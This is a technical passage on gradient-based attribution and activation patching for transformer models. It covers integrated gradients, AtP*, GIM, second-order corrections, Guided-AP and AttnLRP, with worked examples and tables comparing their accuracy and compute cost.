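In the example, the baseline has neither clue and the path raises $a$ and $b$ together from 0 to 1. The score of the first clue is

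$$\int_0^1 5\,\sigma'(10\alpha-3)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(7)-\sigma(-3)\bigr] = 0.476$$

and the second clue gets the same. The path crosses the steep part of the curve, so the average picks up what the gradient at the end misses.

The Shapley value of each clue is also 0.476, the average of the 0.833 it adds if it comes first and the 0.118 it adds if it comes second. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree here because both divide the full change of 0.952 among the clues and give interchangeable clues equal shares. Integrated gradients divides the full change because of the chain rule. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of the parts' contributions, so the integrals of those contributions add up to the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies integrated gradients with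 Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a rule from economics for dividing a joint cost.

In general the two scores differ. The Shapley value averages over every order of switching the parts on one at a time, while integrated gradients follow one straight path that raises them all in proportion. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Because $x_1$ is always the smaller on the straight path, integrated gradients give it all the credit, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

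Integrated gradients also don't give a better estimate of the leave-one-out effect, since their value of 0.476 is about four times the true 0.118. A path that removes only the first clue would give exactly 0.118, but then every part needs its own path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that running a separate ten-step path for each attention head of a model with at least 8 billion parameters would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task.

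### Steps and baselines

Software approximates the integral with an average over $m$ points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding up the scores and taking more steps if the sum differs from the actual change. In the clue example, the actual change is 0.952. Five steps give a total of 0.892, about 6% too low, and ten steps give 0.926.

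With 100 steps, integrated gradients take about as much computation as 300 forward passes. For a text of 100 sentences, this is three times as much as exact leave-one-out scoring. The method therefore saves computation only when there are many parts, or when the alternative is a Shapley estimate from thousands of runs.

The baseline can change the scores more than the number of steps does. If a supposedly neutral baseline had $a$ and $b$ at 0.5, the probability there would already be 0.881, and each clue would score 0.059 instead of 0.476. Real placeholders can have this problem. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model output of 0.07 for a sequence of 100 mask tokens but 1.12 for 100 padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length. A baseline output near zero is desirable because the scores then account for nearly the whole output on the real input.

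Mask tokens are a suitable baseline for models that saw them in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that models that generate text from left to right have no such baseline, and that zero embeddings and padding tokens are both unfamiliar to them. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero embedding by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but they tested it on older types of text model.

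*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compares eight versions of integrated gradients, one for each combination of two baselines, two numbers of steps, and either probabilities or logits.

The extra computation does not always improve the explanation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared gradient times input with 16-step integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One test zeroes words at random, keeping high-scoring words more often, and measures how well the model preserves its original output. Averaged over five datasets, the two methods differed by less than 0.01 on both models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, 16 steps is below the usual range, and the test measures faithfulness to this kind of masking, not approximation error.

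### Where the error arises inside a model

Attention is a common source of saturation. An attention head compares a query, which is a list of numbers from the current token, with the key of each available token. The softmax function then turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one score changes, its weight follows the same S-shaped curve as the clues.

Suppose a token's match score is 6 relative to the others, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998, and a patch lowers the score to −2. The weight falls by 0.878, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.020. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys with large changes in attention.

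They also describe a second failure, in which positive and negative effects nearly cancel. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Opposing effects of this kind occur in GPT-2 Small, where some attention heads take over when an earlier head that copies names stops working. Exact activation patching then shows little effect for the earlier head, although the model normally uses it, so the reference score itself is misleading. Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too. The saturated attention heads are a clear exception, because activation patching measures their effects correctly.

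Large patches cause further errors because of normalisation, the step that rescales a model's internal state to a standard length. For example, suppose a patch replaces the state (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both have length 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged, and the first number falls from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1, 0) is zero along the state's own direction, because normalisation cancels a pure change in length. The gradient estimate of the normalised state is therefore (1, 1), which omits the fall in the first number.

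This may be why attribution patching did badly in Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small when the patch replaced the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. It also did badly on the first MLP, but it did well on most smaller components, such as the outputs of single attention heads. *RelP* (2025), which changes the rules of the backward pass, reports some of its clearest improvements on GPT-2 Small for the residual stream and the MLP outputs.

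It is hard to tell from a component alone whether its score is reliable. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of each neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to a change in that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Most of the error therefore comes from the later layers that the change passes through.

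A poor choice of output can make the method fail completely. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence, a distance between the model's new and original predictions. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) note in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this distance is zero before any change and can never be negative. The starting point is therefore a minimum, where every gradient is zero, which makes every score zero.

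### Measured accuracy

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on the connections between components of a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The two methods agreed weakly (R² = 0.27), and attribution patching overstated the effects by a factor of about two. In the worst cases, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the change.

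Even so, the scores worked well for finding circuits, the small sets of connections that carry out a task. Syed and colleagues tested them on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by other means. On two of the three, attribution patching separated the circuit's connections from the rest better than the leading method based on exact patching, and it performed best overall. Finding a circuit only requires important connections to score higher than unimportant ones, so errors in the size of the scores do little harm. The known circuits are imperfect, which limits what we can conclude from this comparison.

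Zhang and Wang measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true effects.

| Task | Models tested | Error of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, as in the John and Mary example | 5 | 15–22% |
| Choosing a number greater than an earlier one | 4 | 7–44% |
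| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% |

The error varied more between tasks than with model size. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 20% on the name task and 53% on the fact task. The kind of patch may explain part of the difference, because the name task swaps one name for another while the other two tasks insert a random token. The estimate for a single head can also be far off even when the average error is low. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th when its true rank was 7th.

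The largest contrast is between GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5.

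For changes of direction, several layers of π0.5 had estimates near zero or slightly positive, while the true effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these cases raised the correlation only to 0.097. The two models take in language differently, but they also differ in other ways, so the cause is unclear. Wulff and Cangelosi warn against assuming that the method will be reliable on one architecture because it is reliable on another.

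Even for one model, the correlation depends on which parts the comparison includes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effects of removing tokens from responses by Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had scores near zero, where noise matters more.

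### Using gradient scores on an untested model

When nobody has checked gradient scores on a model, the safest use of them is to choose which parts to test first. The evidence does not justify trusting the size of the scores, and the robot study shows that even their sign can be wrong. Results from another model, or from the same model on another task, are weak support for trusting them.

Exact patching of the top-scoring components can reveal scores that are too high, but it cannot find important components whose scores are too low. A low score is especially weak evidence that a component is unimportant when the model is very confident, when the component is a query or key, or when the patch replaces a whole layer's state.

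Finding important components that the gradient estimate scored too low requires testing some low scorers too. For the 120,000 patches in GPT-2 XL, testing a random sample of 200 low scorers would take 200 forward passes. If none had a large effect, we could be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of the rest do, but that could still be 1,800 components. Methods that predict which estimates are unreliable can help choose which components to test exactly.

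## Detecting and correcting gradient errors

Attribution patching replaces everything the model computes after a component with a linear approximation. The available corrections restore some of the real computation, from a single attention step to full reruns for a small sample of components.

### Recomputing attention and blocking layers

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses the two failures they had found, saturated attention and cancelling effects. For a patched query or key, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. With $w$ for the attention weights, the estimate is

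$$(w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial w}$$

In the earlier saturation example, AtP* would use the true fall of 0.878 in the attention weight instead of the gradient's estimate of 0.020, although errors from later layers would remain. Computing the new weights for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The fix for cancelling effects, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer and blocks the gradient through a different layer each time. Consider again the component with a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for which the gradient gave a total of 0.1 instead of 1. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. GradDrop adds up the absolute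 values and divides by the number of layers minus one:

$$\frac{10 + 0 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} = 1$$

The score matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but it is now ten times as large, so a search is much more likely to find the component.

On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They tested how well AtP* ranks components but did not measure the accuracy of its scores. Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP* and measured the error in its scores on the smaller Pythia-410M. The error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons.

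### Estimating joint effects with GIM

Attention can also hide a component from exact patching. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry the value 1, while a third has a weight of 0 and carries the value 0, so the attention head outputs 1. If a patch removes the match score of one of the first two tokens, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the patch removes both scores. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

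The gradient misses these tokens too. With $s_j$ for the attention weight of token $j$ and $g_j$ for the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the token's match score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences are zero and the gradient vanishes.

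Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It flattens the attention weights before computing the softmax gradient. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, for example, become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third token, which carries different information, then has enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing.
- It treats the rescaling factor in normalisation as a constant. Otherwise, shrinking one component makes the others larger, which hides part of the effect.
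- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals that both depend on the patched component. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, with a product of 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

These changes take almost no extra computation, but they change the quantity the method estimates. GIM aims to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together, so its scores can differ from those of single-component patching without being wrong. This helps explain why tests of GIM conflict. GIM also assumes that a patch always changes all the redundant match scores together, which Edin and colleagues call naive. Halving the gradient is also too crude when a component feeds mainly the query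 or mainly the key.

Even exact patching of a single component can misdescribe that component's role. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) find that a component's patching effect includes interaction effects as well as the effect that passes through the component itself.

### The second-order correction

The Taylor expansion from the previous section has a second-order term that attribution patching drops. Zhang and Wang add it back:

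$$\Delta M \approx \delta \cdot \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation. The Hessian $H$ has to cover the whole network after the component, because most of the error comes from later layers. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than no correction.

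Computing $H$ itself would take far too much work, since for an activation of 4,096 numbers it has nearly 17 million entries. The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which takes two backward passes:

1. The first backward pass computes the gradient $g = \nabla M$.
2. Multiplying $g$ by $\delta$ gives a single number, $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$.
3. The second backward pass computes the gradient of that number. Because $\delta$ is fixed, entry $j$ of the result is $\sum_i \delta_i\,\partial^2 M / \partial a_j \partial a_i$, which is entry $j$ of $H\delta$.
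4. Multiplying $H\delta$ by $\delta$ and halving the result gives the correction.

For large patches, a multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each:

$$\Delta M \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{\delta}{K} \cdot \nabla M(a_{k-1}) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

If the curvature changes smoothly along the path, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$, so using five steps instead of one reduces the bound to a twenty-fifth.

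The earlier example with two redundant clues, where $p = \sigma(5a + 5b - 3)$, is simple enough that we can compare all three estimates with the true effect on $p$.

| Change | True effect | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the first clue | +0.833 | +0.226 | +0.737 | +0.854 |
| Removing one of two clues | −0.118 | −0.005 | −0.016 | −0.107 |
| Adding both clues at once | +0.952 | +0.452 | +2.496 | +0.967 |

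The one-step correction works well in the first row. In the second row it is far too small, because the curve is almost flat where the calculation starts. In the third row it predicts that a probability will rise by 2.5, which is impossible. This happens because the curve bends upwards at the start and the correction treats it as bending upwards all the way.

Zhang and Wang's tests on language models include cases of each kind. The table uses the error measure from the previous section, which covers the five components with the largest true effects.

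| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M | choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. A five-step correction fixed this, but neither version helped much on factual recall.

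More steps may not remove the remaining error. Integrated gradients along a separate path for each head should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. But on the name task with Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Part of the error may therefore come from something other than curvature, such as a difference in how the experiments computed the estimates and the true effects.

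### Compute compared with exact patching

On models with at least 8 billion parameters, the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 25 days for integrated gradients with a separate path per head. But exact patching would also be much faster than integrated gradients. It takes one forward pass per head, while ten steps of integrated gradients take about as much computation as 30 forward passes. At that ratio, exact patching would take about 20 hours, which is within the range for the one-step correction.

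The correction therefore saves computation only if the same two backward passes serve many components. Zhang and Wang describe a version that does this by treating the changes to all components as one long list and taking each component's share of $\delta^{\top}H\delta$. However, that share also includes the component's interactions with the others, which would play no part if that component alone were patched. In the two-clue example, this would make each clue's second-order term twice as large as it should be.

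### Flagging unreliable estimates

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the gradient estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla M|}$$

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. A score near 0 means the omitted term is small compared with the estimate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The three changes in the two-clue table score 2.3, 2.5 and 4.5, so all of them would raise a warning. The GPT-2 attention head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th would also raise one, with a score of 1.32. Its true effect was 0.765, but its estimate was 0.174. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

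On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components with a score of at least 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. Skipping the other components loses little because a score below 0.1 means that the omitted term is less than a tenth of the component's estimate. But the score already contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, so anyone who has computed the score can apply the one-step correction without further computation. Selecting components makes more sense when the next step takes more computation, such as the five-step correction or an exact patch.

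The score raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score also misses errors when the output is linear near the starting point and curves only farther away, because the second-order term is then zero.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to correct the estimates for components they have not patched. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the errors within one prompt often having the same sign. For the thousands of neurons in one layer, it works as follows:

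1. Compute gradient estimates for all neurons.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and take the median of the errors, meaning the true effect minus the estimate.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest.
5. Use the exact effects for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

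The median prevents a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.204. Adding 0.204 to every estimate would make most of them worse. In the experiments, the median beat the mean in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues mainly compared Guided-AP with a simpler method that uses the same amount of time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the rest uncorrected. Guided-AP's error was 11% to 26% lower in all nine combinations, which included a model with 32 billion parameters. When they scored the same estimates against a reference with higher numerical precision, its error was 4% to 23% lower.

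The sample of neurons used to compute the median error has to be representative. As a control, Zhang and colleagues used the neurons with the largest estimates instead. Shifting the other estimates by the resulting median increased the error in eight of the nine combinations, because the highest-scoring neurons have unusual errors.

Guided-AP also had a lower error than the second-order correction and took much less time. The table shows results on the name task for the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

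| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Four-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the software ran the patches in batches but the products one at a time.

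All the errors in this table are small, and both Guided-AP and the simpler method found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP mainly improves the many small scores. This matters when adding up the effects of a whole layer, but much less when looking for a few important neurons.

### Carrying corrections to new prompts

Gradient estimates for a component can also have similar errors on different prompts. To use this, Zhang and colleagues took 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads across 50 prompts and computed the average error for each head they measured. They then added that average error to the head's average gradient estimate on 100 new prompts, without running any exact patches on those prompts.

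On factual recall, this correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% on one model and 79% on another. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably again because the sample was unrepresentative. The procedure measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. For example, if a head's true average error is 0.1, a correction of 0.15 reduces the error to 0.05, but a correction of 0.3 increases it to 0.2.

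Even where the corrections helped, Zhang and colleagues project that an analysis would need about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up the time spent on the measurements. With fewer prompts, that time is better spent patching more components exactly.

### Combining approximate scores with exact checks

Guided-AP resembles a general statistical method that combines approximate values for every item with exact values for a random sample. To estimate the average effect of $N$ components, with approximate scores $g_i$ and exact effects $\Delta_i$ for a random sample of $n$, the formula is

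$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (\Delta_i - g_i)$$

The second term estimates the average error of the approximate scores. As *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) explains for predictions of experimental outcomes, this estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute valid confidence intervals for such estimates without assumptions about the source of the predictions. More accurate predictions make the intervals narrower.

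Suppose 10,000 components have an average gradient score of 0.005. We patch 100 random components exactly and find that their true effects exceed their gradient scores by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding this difference gives a corrected average of 0.007, with a standard error of $0.01/\sqrt{100} = 0.001$. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, reaching the same precision without the gradient scores would take 2,500 exact patches.

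This formula uses the mean error because it estimates an average, while Guided-AP uses the median error because it is meant to reduce the typical error of individual scores. Adding the mean error to every score would make their total unbiased but could make most individual scores less accurate.

The same approach works for Shapley values. If $h$ is a simple function fitted to the model's outputs, the rule that scores add when value functions add gives

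$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(h) + \phi_i(v - h)$$

The first term needs no further runs of the large model if $h$ is, for example, a set of decision trees whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. Random sampling can estimate the second term, and the closer $h$ is to $v$, the less noise this adds. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) develops this method and shows that the result is unbiased if $h$ is corrected with different runs from those used to fit it (cross-fitting). If $h$ is only a weighted sum from a Shapley regression, and the same runs are used to fit and correct it, the correction is always zero.

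Even when approximate scores are accurate on average, a single important component can receive a low score. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with the highest AtP* scores, then patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of patching the subsets that include it with the average effect of patching those that don't. They use these differences and their statistical uncertainty to compute an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%, on the largest effect that AtP* missed.

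Every run provides information about every remaining component, which makes the test practical when there are too many components to patch one by one. But the test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. Redundant components break this assumption, so the limit may differ from what single-component patching would find.

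## Propagation rules and attention weights

GIM changes a few steps of the backward pass, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces every step with a rule for dividing credit. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. It divides the output score, such as the logit of the predicted word, among the units of the last layer, then among those of the layer below, and so on down to the input. A unit's share is called its relevance.

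The rules are meant to keep the total constant from layer to layer, a property called conservation. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$ and the model has $L$ layers, then

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = f(x)$$

### The basic rule

Suppose neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$. Each input's share is proportional to what it added to the sum:

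$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

A neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias outputs 4, because the inputs contribute 6 and −2. If the neuron's relevance is also 4, the inputs get relevances of 6 and −2. These equal the leave-one-out effects, because removing the first input would lower the output from 4 to −2 and removing the second would raise it to 6. If later layers give the neuron a relevance of 2, the inputs get 3 and −1.

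With a bias of 1, the output and the relevance would both be 5. The inputs would still get 6 and −2, and the bias would get the remaining 1. The scores therefore add up to the output only if one includes the biases' shares.

When contributions nearly cancel, their relevance shares can become very large. For example, contributions of 6 and −5.9 give an output of 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 60 and −59. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 halves the shares to 30 and −29.5, but half of the relevance is then lost.

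An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so all the output's relevance passes to the input. This is equivalent to replacing the function's slope in the backward pass with the ratio of its output to its input. For a sigmoid with an input of 7, the slope is 0.0009 but the ratio is 0.143, so the signal no longer vanishes where the function levels off. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses substitutions of this kind to implement LRP as a modified version of gradient times input.

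### Products, softmax and normalisation

Transformers contain three operations that the basic rule does not handle well. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for each.

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values. To avoid counting each product twice, AttnLRP gives each factor half the relevance, much as GIM halves the gradient. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2 and each factor gets a relevance of 1.

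Softmax is harder because it returns positive attention weights even when every match score is 0. If a rule passes relevance to a score of 0, the next step divides by that score and the result becomes extremely large. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, two earlier rules produced relevance as large as $10^{15}$. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had avoided the problem with a method now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. Queries and keys then receive no relevance, even though they determine the attention weights.

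AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax instead. With $a_i$ for a match score and $s_i$ for the resulting attention weight, the rule is

$$R_{a_i} = a_i\Bigl(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_k R_{s_k}\Bigr)$$

For example, match scores of 2 and 0 give attention weights of 0.881 and 0.119. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.238 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.762 goes to a notional bias and never reaches the input. AttnLRP therefore trades exact conservation for numerical stability at this step.

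A Taylor expansion of the normalisation step around the actual state would lose about 99% of the relevance. AttnLRP instead treats the rescaling factor as a constant, as CP-LRP and GIM do, and passes the relevance through unchanged.

### Accuracy, time and memory

Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by replacing parts of the input with zeros, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. They then measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A larger area is better, and random scores give an area of about 0.

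| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |

AtMan is a perturbation method that suppresses the attention to one token at a time. KernelSHAP would have taken too much computation on the language models, so the evidence that AttnLRP beats perturbation methods on those models comes only from the comparison with AtMan. On the photographs, KernelSHAP scored about 100 regions per image while AttnLRP scored single pixels, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

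A second test used questions about a passage in which people had marked the answer. On Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was inside the marked answer 96% of the time, against 86% for AtMan. AtMan's positive scores overlapped better with the whole answer (0.83, against 0.72 for AttnLRP). Achtibat and colleagues present this as a test of plausibility, since the model may also use words outside the marked answer.

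LRP needs the internal values from the forward pass. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest. An explanation then takes about as much computation as four forward passes, while methods such as AtMan need one forward pass per token.

Perturbation needs less memory, however. On a machine with 160 GB of graphics memory, it could explain Llama 2 70B on a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the longest the model accepts. AttnLRP ran out of memory on that model even with checkpointing.

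### Conservation and the effect of removal

Conservation rules out very little. A method that gave the whole output score to the first word of every text would satisfy it perfectly.

The two redundant clues from the section on gradients show how a conserving rule can misstate the effect of removing an input. The probability of the right answer was $\sigma(5a+5b-3)$, or 0.999 with both clues present. The rule passes all 0.999 back through the sigmoid to its input, 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. Each clue gets 5/7 of the total, or 0.714, and the bias gets −0.428. These shares sum to 0.999, but removing one clue lowers the probability by only 0.118, and the clue's Shapley value is 0.476.

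*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the divergence to two of AttnLRP's rules. The first splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. In both cases, each number has a leave-one-out effect of 24, because replacing any of them with zero makes the product zero.

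To test this on a trained model, You et al. built two small attention networks without softmax that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. A method's scores can therefore be independent of the order of multiplication and still not match the effects of removal.

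The other source of divergence is the softmax rule. You et al. argue that it can assign relevance to uniform attention, which a softmax produces by default, without evidence from the input. The rule's Taylor expansion can also miss the large effect of removing a token when the match scores are large but similar. They tested the rule's influence by comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, on BERT-base, a 12-layer text classifier. The table gives the correlation with leave-one-out and the area between removal curves.

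| Method | Short film reviews (SST): correlation | SST: area | Long film reviews (IMDB): correlation | IMDB: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on short reviews but hardly changed it on long ones. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's rules sometimes did better. This comparison changes both the softmax rule and the split between weights and values, so it cannot fully separate their effects.

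You et al. suggest propagating relevance through a whole attention block as a single unit, so that the order of operations inside it no longer matters, but they do not develop or test this fix. Their evidence comes from BERT and toy networks, so the correlations may differ on large generative models.

A low correlation with leave-one-out does not prove that LRP misdescribes the model. In the same results, both LRP variants had a larger area between removal curves than leave-one-out, by a factor of two on long reviews. These curves measure the effect of removing many words together, and long reviews tend to repeat their verdict. Leave-one-out gives each repetition a low score, while LRP can give all of them high scores.

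LRP may measure something different from what removal measures. Arras and colleagues describe LRP as dividing up the predicted logit, whereas gradients explain how the logit would respond to small changes. On this view, LRP shows how the model computed its score, while removal shows what would happen without a part.

This reply is reasonable for redundant words but does not fully address the product of 2, 3 and 4. Nothing in the computation requires an equal split at each step, even if, as a defender could argue, the order of multiplication is part of how the model computes its answer. A user who wants to know how deleting a sentence would change the output still has to delete it and rerun the model.

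### Adding position and scoring components

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier rules ignore positional encodings, which give a transformer the position of each token. In some models, the first layer receives the sum of a token's embedding $E$ and its positional vector $P$. The basic rule assigns the position a share $P/(P+E)$ of the relevance, which earlier methods left out. Many current models instead encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer. For these models, their method collects the relevance of the rotations separately in each layer.

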